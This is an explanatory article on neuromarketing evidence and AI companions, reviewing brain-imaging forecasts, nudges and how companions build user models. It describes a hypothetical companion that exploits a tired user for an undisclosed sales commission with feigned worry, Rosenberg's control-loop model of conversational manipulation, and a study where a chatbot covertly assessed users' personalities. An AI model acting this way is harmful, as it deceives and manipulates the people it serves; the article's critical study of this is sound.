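# Neuromarketing Through AI Companions and the Line Between Persuasion and Manipulation

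## What neuromarketing and AI companions are

Neuromarketing is the use of brain and body measurements, or findings drawn from them, to design and test marketing. An AI companion is a conversational AI product with a lasting character that maintains an ongoing relationship with its user. Neuromarketing developed in market research, where companies test how a small group of volunteers reacts to an advertisement before paying to show it to millions. A companion deals with one person at a time, often for months. Combining the two raises the question of whether a system that talks with someone every day, remembers the conversations and answers with apparent feeling can use what marketers know about emotion and attention to change what that person wants, buys or decides.

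### Measuring people, and applying the lessons

Researchers were using pupil size to predict sales in the 1960s, according to *Beyond Self-Report*, a review of these methods by Bell, Vogt and colleagues (2018). *Is EEG Suitable for Marketing Research?*, a later review, dates the word "neuromarketing" only to 2002. Then as now, marketers measured the body because people cannot always report what moved them, and sometimes would rather not.

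Four methods come up most often in neuromarketing. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain while a person lies in a scanner. It shows roughly where activity rises, with a delay of some seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. It detects changes within milliseconds but locates them poorly. Eye tracking uses a camera to record where a person's gaze rests and for how long, which is evidence of attention and much weaker evidence of liking. Researchers measure skin conductance by passing a small current between sensors on the palm, where sweat makes the skin conduct better. People do not control this sweating, so it is a useful sign of arousal (bodily alertness), but it does not distinguish delight from disgust. Bell and colleagues also warn that room temperature, caffeine and the time of day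 disturb the reading.

One experiment in their review shows why marketers find this appealing. Participants watched two television advertisements for the same skincare product, which differed only in a subtle extra hand gesture the model made in one of them. Participants had higher skin conductance for the version with the gesture, although they reported noticing no difference. In an earlier study, people had chosen the product more often in a shelf test after seeing that version. A single pair of advertisements is weak evidence for a general rule, and how well brain data predict real sales is a separate question.

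Neuromarketing in the other sense requires no sensors. *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Trends and Impact of Neuromarketing Research* defines the field as applying "rules and techniques derived from neuroscience and cognitive psychology" to marketing. By that definition, a copywriter practices neuromarketing by applying a supposed lesson they have read about, such as that unpredictable rewards hold attention or that emotional scenes stay in memory.

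*Unlocking the Subconscious Consumer Bias*, a survey of EEG research, favours a stricter definition of neuromarketing, under which a study must use neuroimaging directly. It argues that every marketing campaign aims to cause some brain activity that ends in a purchase, so a looser definition would cover all of marketing. The objection is fair, because salespeople used a warm tone and well-timed compliments long before brain scanners existed, and adding the prefix "neuro" gives such techniques authority without adding evidence. The looser definition is worth keeping only where someone can trace a technique to an actual finding.

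A text companion can use neuromarketing only in this looser sense, because it receives the user's words and their timing but has no sensors on the user's body. A voice companion also receives tone of voice, and one with camera access could receive facial expressions. Analysing these signals comes closer to measurement, and a company could do it without the user noticing. The results would be patchy, though. Bell and colleagues describe a study in which researchers secretly filmed people tasting orange juice. Analysis of their faces detected dislike but missed liking, perhaps because natural signs of pleasure are so slight. Measuring gaze, skin or brain signals would require more hardware. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, lists eye trackers, skin sensors and EEG among the sensors that could feed a system running on AI glasses. For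 now, a companion on an ordinary phone applies neuromarketing's findings mostly without using its instruments.

### The parts of a companion

An AI companion is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever it receives. The same model might draft emails in one product and play a devoted friend in another, depending mostly on what the developer builds around it.

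The persona is the character the companion presents, including its name, voice, manner and apparent feelings. A developer can create one with written instructions sent to the model with each message, with further training, or both. A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so the product provides memory by saving notes about the user and giving the model the relevant ones later. These notes and whatever the system has inferred from them make up the user model. If a user mentions a sister's illness in March, the companion may ask about her in May because software retrieved a line of text, though the user may feel remembered.

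An AI companion's voice and appearance are added to its language model. Rosenberg explains in *Conversational Agents* that these systems generally convert speech to text before the language model processes it, while newer models can also take in sound and video to supplement the words. A synthetic voice or an animated face, called an avatar, then delivers the reply. Notifications are the simplest part and easy to overlook, but they let the product start a conversation without waiting for the user to open the app.

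A general assistant such as ChatGPT may have all of these parts too, but people come to it with a task and can leave when the task is done, while a companion app such as Character.AI or Replika offers the relationship itself. Users often blur this distinction. In the survey behind Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 83% of the people classed as companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. The question covered use for any purpose, so ChatGPT was not necessarily the companion in each case. But 19% had named their chatbot and 16% had customised its personality, in effect creating a persona on whichever product they used.

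### Who uses them, and who pays

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the definition. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots. Of all adults, 4% used them for companionship, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 3% used Character.AI. Use was higher among adults aged 18 to 29, of whom 7% used chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

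Elon University's figure, from May 2026, is far higher, at 27% of adult internet users. Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 4,031 people and counted as companion users those who used AI at least occasionally and had turned to it in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including loneliness, romantic chat, advice on personal matters and simple amusement. Amusement probably accounts for much of the total, since a quarter of all adults in the Pew survey used chatbots for fun. And 53% of Elon's companion users said they did not consider their AI a friend. Pew's 4% is therefore the safer estimate of companionship in the ordinary sense. Elon's figure is better read as a count of people who bring some part of their personal life, or their idle time, to a chatbot.

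Children's use of AI companions is harder to measure. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 for its 2026 census. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used "an AI chatbot or companion". That wording covers both homework help and simulated romance, so the figure doesn't show how many children used companions.

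*The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) reports that essentially all consumer AI revenue has come from subscriptions or usage charges. In August 2026, only 4.5% of American consumers had an active personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The top tenth of spenders accounted for roughly half of the spending Moore could observe. Moore writes for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. The figures describe consumer AI in general, and companions may differ, particularly since the ranking now leaves out products designed mainly for sexual content.

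A company that charges a subscription earns money for as long as the user stays, and one that charges by usage earns more when the user talks more. Neither model gives the company a direct reason to care which products the user buys, but advertising and sales commissions do. Moore suggests that consumer AI may need a new business model or "possibly, an old one", and notes that earlier consumer products earned their money indirectly, through advertisements or transactions. Ads have begun to appear in chatbots.

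### Conversation as a control system

In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), Louis Rosenberg of the company Unanimous AI uses control theory to describe how the parts could work together. Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal. Rosenberg's example is a thermostat. The homeowner sets a temperature, and a thermometer measures the actual one. The controller compares the two and turns up the heat if the house is too cold. The thermometer then measures again.

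When the system being controlled is a person instead of a house, the conversational agent is the controller. A third party, such as a corporate sponsor, supplies the goal, which Rosenberg calls an influence objective. For example, the goal might be to get the user to buy a particular product. The agent tries to influence the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats, a process that Rosenberg remarks people usually just call a conversation.

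Rosenberg answers the objection that human salespeople have always done the same thing by arguing that AI systems will read people more finely, down to facial movements too slight for a human to notice, and will keep records of which arguments work on whom. In the 2026 chapter, Rosenberg adds that the agent may have a great deal of information about the user, while the user can learn nothing from the agent's face or voice because both are fabricated. These are arguments and forecasts, and neither work contains an experiment. The point about records applies well to AI companions, since a memory that lasts for months is one of their selling points, but the point about facial movements doesn't apply to text companions.

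For a companion it helps to split the loop more finely than Rosenberg does, because his "adjust" covers two different abilities, and because the character that delivers a message may matter as much as the wording:

1. Observe the user: what they write, when, and in what tone.
2. Update the user model with what the observation suggests.
3. Choose a message that serves the objective, given that model.
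4. Deliver it through the persona.
5. Observe the response, and go round again.

The thermostat comparison is useful partly because it shows what a companion lacks. A thermostat works because its thermometer is accurate and its furnace reliably heats the house. A companion has to guess from users' sentences whether they want to buy something, and it can't be sure how they will respond to a message. Some people will ignore even a well-chosen message, and others will take offence. If the guesses are poor or the messages weak, the loop can run for months and achieve very little.

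The goal can also come from the developer rather than a sponsor. Training a model to produce longer conversations sets a goal, even if no one at the company thinks of it as influence.

### A tired user and a sleep product

In an invented case, Dana has talked most evenings since spring with a companion named Wren. The company behind Wren has a deal with a maker of magnesium gummies and earns a commission on each sale.

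At 11:40 p.m., Dana writes that she slept four hours last night and cannot face tomorrow's meeting. The system now has her message and the time (observe). Its notes already include a new job and two earlier complaints about sleep. It adds this third complaint, infers that she is exhausted now, and retrieves a note that she tends to follow personal suggestions and skip over statistics (update the user model). It could simply sympathise, suggest a regular bedtime, point out that three bad spells might be worth mentioning to a doctor, or bring up the gummies. It picks the gummies because of the commission, and writes something more personal instead of citing the research on magnesium (choose a message).

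In the usual affectionate voice, Wren tells Dana about being worried for her, says she deserves one decent night, and links to gummies that might help (deliver through the persona). Dana answers that she hates supplements. The system records the dislike, and the next evening Wren mentions a lavender pillow spray from the same company (observe the response, and begin again).

A small change could make the exchange look harmless. Without the commission, the same loop might have picked the regular bedtime, and Dana might have been glad that Wren remembered her earlier complaints. Good friends and good doctors also observe, remember and adapt. Three things look suspect in Dana's case: a payment she does not know about, a claim of worry from a system that may feel none, and a sales pitch that reaches her when she is least able to weigh it. Whether any of these makes the exchange manipulation,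 meaning influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, depends on definitions that philosophers dispute.

It also matters whether the scheme would work. The story assumes that software can tell from a few lines how Dana is feeling and what sort of appeal suits her, that a fitted appeal sells more gummies than a plain advertisement, and that her fondness for Wren makes her more likely to buy. Each assumption can be tested, and some may hold while others fail. So for every step of the loop, we need to find out whether anyone has shown that it works and when using it on someone is wrong.

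## How well neuromarketing works

There is evidence that brain activity in a few dozen volunteers carries some information about how a large audience will respond to a message, sometimes including information missing from the volunteers' own answers. That can help a company choose between two advertisements, but the evidence doesn't support neuromarketing's broader commercial promise that brain data reveal what makes people buy. It is much less clear whether such data would help an AI companion choose its next sentence to someone like Dana.

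### Reward, social thinking and a small effect

*Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (Scholz, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best single estimate. It is a mega-analysis, meaning that it pools the raw data from multiple studies, in this case 16 fMRI datasets covering 572 people, 739 messages and 21,688 trials. Processing all the data the same way leaves each laboratory less room to choose the analysis that makes its results look best. Failed experiments may still be missing, since all 16 datasets came from the co-authors' own experiments.

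The messages included antismoking campaigns, crowdfunding pages, product advertisements and movie trailers. Participants viewed them in a scanner and then rated them or said whether they meant to act on them. The team also gathered figures on how larger, unscanned groups responded to the same messages, including clicks on web banners, donations and video views.

The team tested two sets of brain regions. The reward system includes the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, small structures deep in the brain that respond when a person anticipates something good. The mentalizing system, which includes the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, is active when people think about themselves or work out what others think and feel. More activity in either system was associated with more effective messages, both among the people in the scanner and in the larger audiences. Mentalizing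 activity helped forecast the larger audiences' response even after the researchers accounted for the participants' own ratings, according to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a "common currency" for effective communication*.

Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* reports that activity in emotion-related regions tracked how well messages did with large audiences, but did not predict their effect on the people scanned. Scholz suggests that low-level emotional responses may be more universal than other responses, so those of a small group may better predict how a large one will react. The team had not predicted this result, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

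The overall effect is small. Scholz, Chan and Falk told Dolan that it came to a Cohen's d of about 0.22 for large audiences. Cohen's d expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. To turn it into a correlation, divide d by the square root of d² + 4:

r = 0.22 / √(0.22² + 4) ≈ 0.11

Squaring r gives 0.012, so brain activity accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in how well the messages did. The conversion assumes two groups of equal size, as if the messages had been split into a high-activity half and a low-activity half. If the scores in both halves also follow bell curves of the same width, a message picked at random from the high half does better than one from the low half about 56% of the time. An advertiser spending millions might well pay for those odds, but they fall far short of a "buy button" in the brain. The effect also varies around this average between kinds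 of message, for reasons the researchers cannot yet explain.

### Bigger numbers from single campaigns

Earlier studies of single markets had reported stronger forecasts. In 2012 Gregory Berns and Sara Moore compared three years of song sales with the brain activity of 27 adolescents who had listened to 15-second clips. Sales correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, the region that contains the nucleus accumbens, but not with how much the adolescents said they liked the songs. Fuqua School of Business' *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success* describes a later study that compared several physiological measures of viewers' responses to television advertisements and found that activity in the same region best predicted which ads succeeded in the market.

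In *Functional Brain Imaging Predicts Public Health Campaign Success* (2016), O'Donnell, Tompson and colleagues scanned 50 smokers while they looked at antismoking messages. They measured activity in a part of the medial prefrontal cortex that is active when people think about themselves, and compared it with the response to 400,000 campaign emails carrying the same messages. Together with the smokers' own ratings, this activity accounted for up to 65% of the variation in response. Brain activity predicted the response only for messages that made strong negative arguments against smoking, not for neutral images of similar composition.

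In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources*, a study of another antismoking campaign, banners drew fewer clicks when smokers' brain responses to them resembled known patterns for negative emotion and vividness. The two campaigns' findings don't give marketers a simple rule about frightening smokers. They can both be true, since thinking about oneself is different from feeling bad, and people may treat a banner differently from an email.

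Single studies report much more than 1% partly because they usually average brain activity over all the participants before comparing messages, which cancels out a lot of noise, and because they stick to one kind of message. Luck and selection probably explain some of the rest. Katherine Button and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the median neuroscience study had about a 21% chance of detecting a true effect. When the chance is that low, the studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only an overestimate is large enough to reach statistical significance.

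### Why a few brains can forecast a crowd

It is still puzzling that a scan could ever forecast a market better than the choices of the people in the scanner. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation. They start from a standard economic model in which the appeal, or utility, of an option o to an individual i has two parts:

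U(i, o) = V_a(o) + V_i(o)

V_a is the part that people share, and V_i is the part specific to one person. For a film project seeking donations, V_a might be the appeal of a striking photograph, and V_i might be one donor's boredom with sailing.

In a market of a million people, the personal parts largely cancel out, so the shared part decides which option does best. They cancel only partly in a sample of 32. If personal parts vary between people with a standard deviation of σ, their average across the sample has a standard error of σ/√32, or about 0.18σ. If all 32 people are in their twenties and live near the same university, their personal parts may also lean the same way, and recruiting more people like them won't correct that bias.

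A measurement that captured mostly the shared part would therefore forecast better than the sample's own choices. Genevsky and colleagues think activity in the nucleus accumbens provides such a measurement because it reflects an early emotional response that most people share. The medial prefrontal cortex later combines that response with memories and circumstances, which differ more from person to person.

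The researchers took brain scans from two earlier experiments and used only the response to the first four seconds of each film project or video clip to try to forecast what people online would prefer. In the first experiment, 32 people decided whether to put real money into 36 film projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. In the second, 33 people watched 32 YouTube clips and could skip the rest of any clip after a few seconds. To measure online preferences, the researchers then recruited 2,956 people to choose between pairs of the film projects, and 992 to say, after 15 seconds of each clip, whether they wanted to keep watching.

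| What the forecast used | R², film projects | R², video clips |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the scanned group | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| Brain activity (two regions) | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| Both | 0.311 | 0.227 |

R² is the share of the variation between projects, or between clips, that a forecast accounts for. The brain forecast has a slight advantage because it uses two measurements instead of one. After the usual adjustment for this, its R² for the film projects is still 0.21, against 0.07 for the other forecast.

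Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the online crowd's preferences. Medial prefrontal activity predicted individual participants' choices trial by trial, but had no significant association with the crowd's preferences. Accumbens responses were also more similar across participants, as the theory requires.

The researchers divided the online group into quarters by how closely people resembled the scanned volunteers in age, education and other respects. For the film projects, the volunteers' choices forecast results for the most similar quarter about as well as their brain activity did, with an R² of 0.19 against 0.21. For the least similar quarter, their choices were a much weaker predictor than their brain activity, at 0.08 against 0.23. So in that experiment, asking people who resembled the audience was nearly as good as scanning them. In the video experiment, though, the volunteers'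 choices were useless for forecasting results even among people who resembled them.

Genevsky and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller groups from their volunteers and found that the brain forecast became statistically significant at 14 people for the film projects and 23 for the clips. They conclude that 20 to 25 volunteers seem to be enough. However, the experiments also had few messages to compare, only 36 projects and 32 clips, and scanning more volunteers does not fix that.

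The "market" here also consisted of paid online volunteers, so the 0.25 does not mean a quarter of the variation in sales. The volunteers' preferences bore little relation to results on the real sites, with correlations of 0.12 for Kickstarter and 0.24 for YouTube, neither of them significant. The online groups aren't the only evidence, though, because the original papers on these two experiments did report forecasts of real funding and real viewing.

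According to the theory, the signal that best forecasts crowds is the part of a response that people share. A companion talks with one person, whose choice also depends on the personal part, so group scans are less useful for predicting that choice. Scanning 25 strangers could not have revealed that Dana hates supplements, but she told Wren so in one sentence. A company could use group scans to find an appeal that works slightly better on average and have its companion use it on everyone. But a company with millions of users can learn the same thing by trying two versions and counting the purchases. Tailoring the appeal to each user is a different method and needs its own evidence.

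### Reading a mind from a brain region

A forecast can be useful even if nobody knows what the brain activity means. But marketers usually go further in their reports and tell the client that an ad made people feel trust, desire or fear. This involves reverse inference, which means working backwards from activity in a brain region to a mental state. For example, they might reason that because fear activates the amygdala, an ad that activated the amygdala must have frightened people. This doesn't follow, because other things activate the amygdala too.

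Bayes' rule shows how much such an inference is worth:

P(state | activity) = P(activity | state) × P(state) / P(activity)

The more often a brain region is active for any reason, the weaker the evidence its activity provides for any particular mental process. Russell Poldrack worked through an example in 2006 using a database of published brain scans. Activity in Broca's area, probably the brain's best-known language region, raised the probability that a person was doing a language task from 50% to only 69%.

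In 2011 the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom wrote in the *New York Times* that people literally love their iPhones. His evidence was that the phones had activated the insula, a brain region, in 16 volunteers. More than forty neuroscientists signed a reply pointing out that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies. Insula activity is also linked to disgust, so Lindstrom could as easily have concluded that the volunteers were disgusted.

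Researchers can infer mental processes more reliably by comparing the whole pattern of brain activity with maps compiled from many earlier studies. Chan, Boksem and colleagues (2023) did this in *Neural Signals of Video Advertisement Liking*, using scans of 113 people in two countries who watched 85 video ads. Their estimates of processes such as memory, emotion and social thinking predicted how much people later said they liked the ads. This is still reverse inference, so the estimates could be wrong, and the study measured liking rather than buying. The claim that the nucleus accumbens registers an early emotional response is also a reverse inference, although decades of research support it.

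EEG costs far less than fMRI and also has some forecasting results. *ViASNet (2026)*, a paper on predicting where viewers look in video ads, lists four studies that link EEG to preferences for movie trailers, viewing decisions or commercial success, and two that link it to how videos perform on YouTube. In one of these, from 2015, Maarten Boksem and Ale Smidts found that one frequency band tracked which films a viewer preferred, while a faster band tracked box-office success. The split between individual and crowd therefore also appears in EEG.

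EEG has serious weaknesses, though. Scalp electrodes pick up little from structures as deep as the nucleus accumbens, so EEG largely misses the fMRI signal with the best forecasting record. With 32 electrodes, five frequency bands and ten time windows, researchers also have 1,600 possible measurements per ad, and about 80 of them will look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Unless a team chooses its measurement in advance or tests it on new ads, it is hard to know whether a good result is due to chance.

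Some studies also don't check the outcome. *Is EEG Suitable for Marketing Research?* describes one that compared advertisements for health and social causes. Alpha waves over the parietal area, towards the back of the head, dropped during only one of the ads, which suggested that it would be the most effective. Testing that hypothesis would mean running all of the ads and counting what people do. The same review cites an experiment in which rational ads engaged a region involved in evaluating rewards, while emotional ones engaged regions for attention, vigilance and memory. A vendor could present either pattern to a client as a sign that their ad works.

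Brain science can also make a weak explanation more persuasive. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that non-experts were more satisfied with bad explanations of psychological findings when these included irrelevant brain science. Brain maps in a neuromarketing report may sway a client in much the same way.

### From forecasting to design

Even if accumbens activity is correlated with successful ads, changing an ad to produce more of it would not necessarily sell more of the product, just as moving a barometer's needle would not bring rain. The activity might reflect some quality of a good ad, such as a clear story, and a designer could find ways to raise the activity without making the story any clearer.

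Genevsky and colleagues mention a possible way to influence funding decisions. Requests for small loans that show a happy face can increase accumbens activity and are also more likely to get funding. So far, though, the link between brain activity and persuasion is only a correlation. A proper test would randomly assign people to messages designed to raise the activity or to good messages designed without brain data, then compare what people did. The mega-analysis team told Dolan that such experiments are the next step.

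Designers can now approximate a brain scan without using a scanner. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a Meta model that predicts the fMRI response to video, sound and text. The researchers trained and tested it on more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people. For most individuals in the test data, the model's prediction was closer to the group's average response than that person's own scan was.

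Vendors quickly began using the model. In its *Technical Manifesto*, NeuroPeer offers to predict how brains will respond to a client's content "without a single participant". *Ad Brain Scorer*, a public web tool, uses the same model to score an uploaded ad on seven dimensions supposedly relevant to advertising.

Even before looking at any results, there is reason to doubt how useful TRIBE v2 is for neuromarketing. It computes its prediction from the ad alone, so the output cannot contain information about people's reactions that was not already in the ad or in the model's training. At best, it describes the ad in a more useful form. The model is also two to three times less accurate for deep brain structures, which include the nucleus accumbens, than for the cortex. It predicts the average brain better than any particular one. An hour or less of a person's own fMRI scans improves its predictions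 for that person, but chatbot users do not usually provide scans.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested the commercial idea directly. They ran the released model on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, calculated how strongly each second should drive the cortex, and compared the results with YouTube's record of which moments people replay most. After adjusting for viewers' tendency to replay openings, they found a correlation of 0.058, which is indistinguishable from zero and no better than they got from the loudness of the soundtrack. Their data rule out a correlation much above 0.14. The predictions also didn't pick out videos with more views or likes, though this part of the test was weak because all 48 videos were already popular.

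The researchers then trained a second model to find replayed moments in the predicted brain activity, and it reached a correlation of 0.47. A control that ignored the brain data and guessed the average replay curve every time also reached 0.47. The second model had learned that people replay the beginnings of videos. A vendor who skipped the control could have advertised the 0.47 in good faith. According to the paper, the released model of brain activity covers only the surface of the brain and leaves out the nucleus accumbens, so a version that included it might do better.

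Memory is a more promising target. Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, used TRIBE v2 to predict which short videos people would remember, and compared it with the visual model that TRIBE v2 is built on. The extra step of predicting brain activity is worthwhile only if it improves on the visual features alone. It did so on one collection of videos (a rank correlation of 0.42 against 0.37) but did worse on another (0.54 against 0.59).

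Dang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Remembering*, went on to use the model for design. Their system works in a loop:

1. A language model writes a prompt, and a video generator turns it into a five-second clip.
2. TRIBE v2 predicts the brain's response to the clip.
3. A formula fitted to human memory data converts the predicted activity in 200 brain regions into a memorability score.
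4. The language model receives the score, along with the regions that raised or lowered it, and rewrites the prompt.

After 20 rounds, the system keeps the version that scores best on memorability and faithfulness to the original prompt. Thirty people watched a long stream of clips and pressed a key whenever they recognised one. They recognised 85% of the system's clips and 77% of those from a leading commercial generator.

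Dang and colleagues used predicted brain responses to design content that had a measurable effect on people. But the comparison clips came from a different video generator, so the experiment can't show how much of the eight-point gain was due to the brain model. They also tested versions of the system without the regional feedback, which scored lower, but the scores came from software rather than viewers. The changes associated with higher scores included close-ups and sudden motion, techniques that film-makers discovered without neuroscience. Remembering a clip also doesn't show that a viewer will buy the sponsor's product.

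Other teams work in reverse, starting from a brain response and finding content to match it. *NeuroVolve (2025)* evolves images towards chosen patterns of predicted brain activity, using models fitted to eight people who had each viewed thousands of pictures in a scanner. This method can tailor images to an individual brain, but collecting that much data from ordinary customers is impractical. In *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference*, Bracher, Intes and Radev (2026) had language models write news headlines with set levels of qualities such as pleasantness and excitement, converted the headlines to speech and ran them through TRIBE v2. They could recover the settings from the predicted brain maps, and they suggest the approach could help design stimuli that evoke a specific brain state.

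This last method matters most for companions because it works with words. A developer could in principle have a companion draft ten replies, score each one by its predicted brain response and send the highest-scoring one. But Bracher and colleagues have shown only that the predicted brain response to a headline preserves its emotional tone, which a language model can judge directly from the text. None of these experiments tested whether content designed around brain responses changes what anyone believes or buys.

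### Subliminal messages

People feared hidden influence on buyers long before brain scanning. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed the words "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for anyone to notice. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by about 18%. The public was alarmed, and lawmakers still write bans on subliminal techniques. Vicary never published his data. In 1962 he told *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little to be meaningful, and called the affair a gimmick.

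Broadcasters had already tried the method. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "telephone now" hundreds of times during a Sunday evening programme, but calls did not go up. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, many wrote in that they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn.

Anthony Greenwald and colleagues ran a neater test of the same thing in 1991. They gave volunteers commercial self-help tapes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, and secretly swapped the labels on half of them. After a month, neither kind of tape had had the effect its makers claimed, but many volunteers still believed they had improved in whichever respect the label promised.

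Subliminal messages can have a small effect on what people choose. In 2006 Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus repeatedly flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" for 23 milliseconds during a computer task, then asked participants which of two drinks they would prefer. Thirsty people chose Lipton Ice more often than thirsty people who had seen a meaningless string of letters, but the brand name had no effect on people who weren't thirsty. The effect was small, and participants made their choice in a quiet laboratory soon after the name was flashed. In 1996 Charles Trappey combined 23 studies of subliminal advertising and consumer choice and found an average correlation of about 0.06, which accounts for less than half of 1% of the variance.

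This is of little use in a text companion because users can see everything it writes. They are more likely to miss the reason for a message than its wording.

### Scarcity, anchors and defaults

Much of the neuromarketing that needs no sensors applies older findings from the psychology of choice. Scarcity means telling customers that few items or little time remain. Anchoring means showing a high number first so that the real price looks modest, and social proof means mentioning how many other people have bought a product. A default is whatever happens if the customer does nothing, such as a subscription renewing automatically. An AI companion can use all of these techniques in ordinary conversation, so they are more relevant to companions than brain scanning is.

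Behavioural scientists call many such techniques nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or prices. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 440 measured effects from over 200 publications and found an average d of 0.43, about twice the brain-activity effect in the mega-analysis. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied the same year that this average was much too high because studies in which a nudge fails often stay unpublished. After correcting for this statistically, they estimated an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

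Such corrections depend on assumptions about which results are missing. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of that problem by obtaining the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised take-up of the behavior the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to publication bias. The effect in the complete records is small but clearly above zero, which suggests that Maier's correction may be slightly too large, or that an average over so many different techniques means little.

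The techniques differ a great deal in how well they work. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found an average d of 0.68. Publication bias may have inflated that figure too, but defaults are plausibly stronger than most nudges because they work even on people who pay no attention. Even Maier's group left open whether nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, work.

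Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on people's judgments, is very reliable when people estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest. The Many Labs project of 2014, in which 36 research groups repeated classic experiments, found this effect consistently. Anchoring's effect on what people will pay is less certain. Zacharias Maniadis and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on this in the same year and found a much weaker effect than the original.

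The most useful evidence on scarcity and social proof comes from shops. Will Browne and Mike Swarbrick Jones analysed 6,700 online retail experiments in 2017 for Qubit, a company that sold the software for running them. Notices about low stock raised revenue per visitor by an average of 2.9%, and messages about what other customers were doing raised it by 2.3%. Most cosmetic changes, such as a different button colour, had almost no effect.

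A 2.9% gain is well worth having for a shop with a million visitors. If 3% of them would have bought something anyway and the whole gain comes from extra buyers, the notice changes the decision of roughly one visitor in 1,150.

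## How a companion infers personality, mood and needs

An online shop shows its low-stock notice to every visitor, including the great majority whose decision it won't change. A companion that knew enough about its users could choose whom to persuade and when. It gathers that knowledge in the first half of the loop, when the system observes the user and updates the user model. Language models do this well when users say what they want or how they feel, but much less well when the model has to infer it.

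### What goes into the user model

A companion receives the user's words, their timing and, in some products, voice or video. It may also receive photographs, which can reveal things the user never mentioned, such as a messy kitchen or a medicine bottle. The remaining information comes from notes saved from earlier conversations.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates memory (pieces of what a user said earlier) from inference (what the system concluded). In its example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help write a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has not described her job, her health or her relationship with the manager, but a language model can make a plausible guess at all three because it was trained on a great deal of text about how workplaces operate.

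*Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes one way to turn conversations into a user model. A language model condenses the user's messages into short summaries, and the software stores each summary with tags, a date and links to related memories. The language model also keeps a profile of the user, which starts as a form with empty categories that the model fills in and revises as the conversations continue.

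*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, who donated their data. The users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of them. About half of the memories held psychological information. Of those, 73% recorded a wish, preference or goal, and 14% recorded an emotion. One entry recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and wanted more companionship. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive details unless the user asks. A companion that invites personal conversation would presumably collect more information of this kind.

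### Guessing personality

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). To test a language model, researchers have it estimate people's trait scores from their writing or conversation, then correlate the estimates with the same people's questionnaire scores. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the estimates are useless.

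*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer personality from Facebook posts. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with users' self-reported scores, which was about as accurate as older programs trained specifically for the task.

A chatbot can also ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4. GPT-4 then estimated each person's Big Five traits from the transcript. The average correlation between these estimates and questionnaire scores was 0.12 when the chatbot was told only to be a helpful assistant, 0.22 when it was told to get to know the person, and 0.44 when it was told to assess the traits without the person finding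 out. People found the secret assessment about as natural and pleasant as the getting-to-know-you chat. A developer could therefore make a companion's estimates much more accurate by changing a few lines of its instructions, and users might enjoy the conversation just as much.

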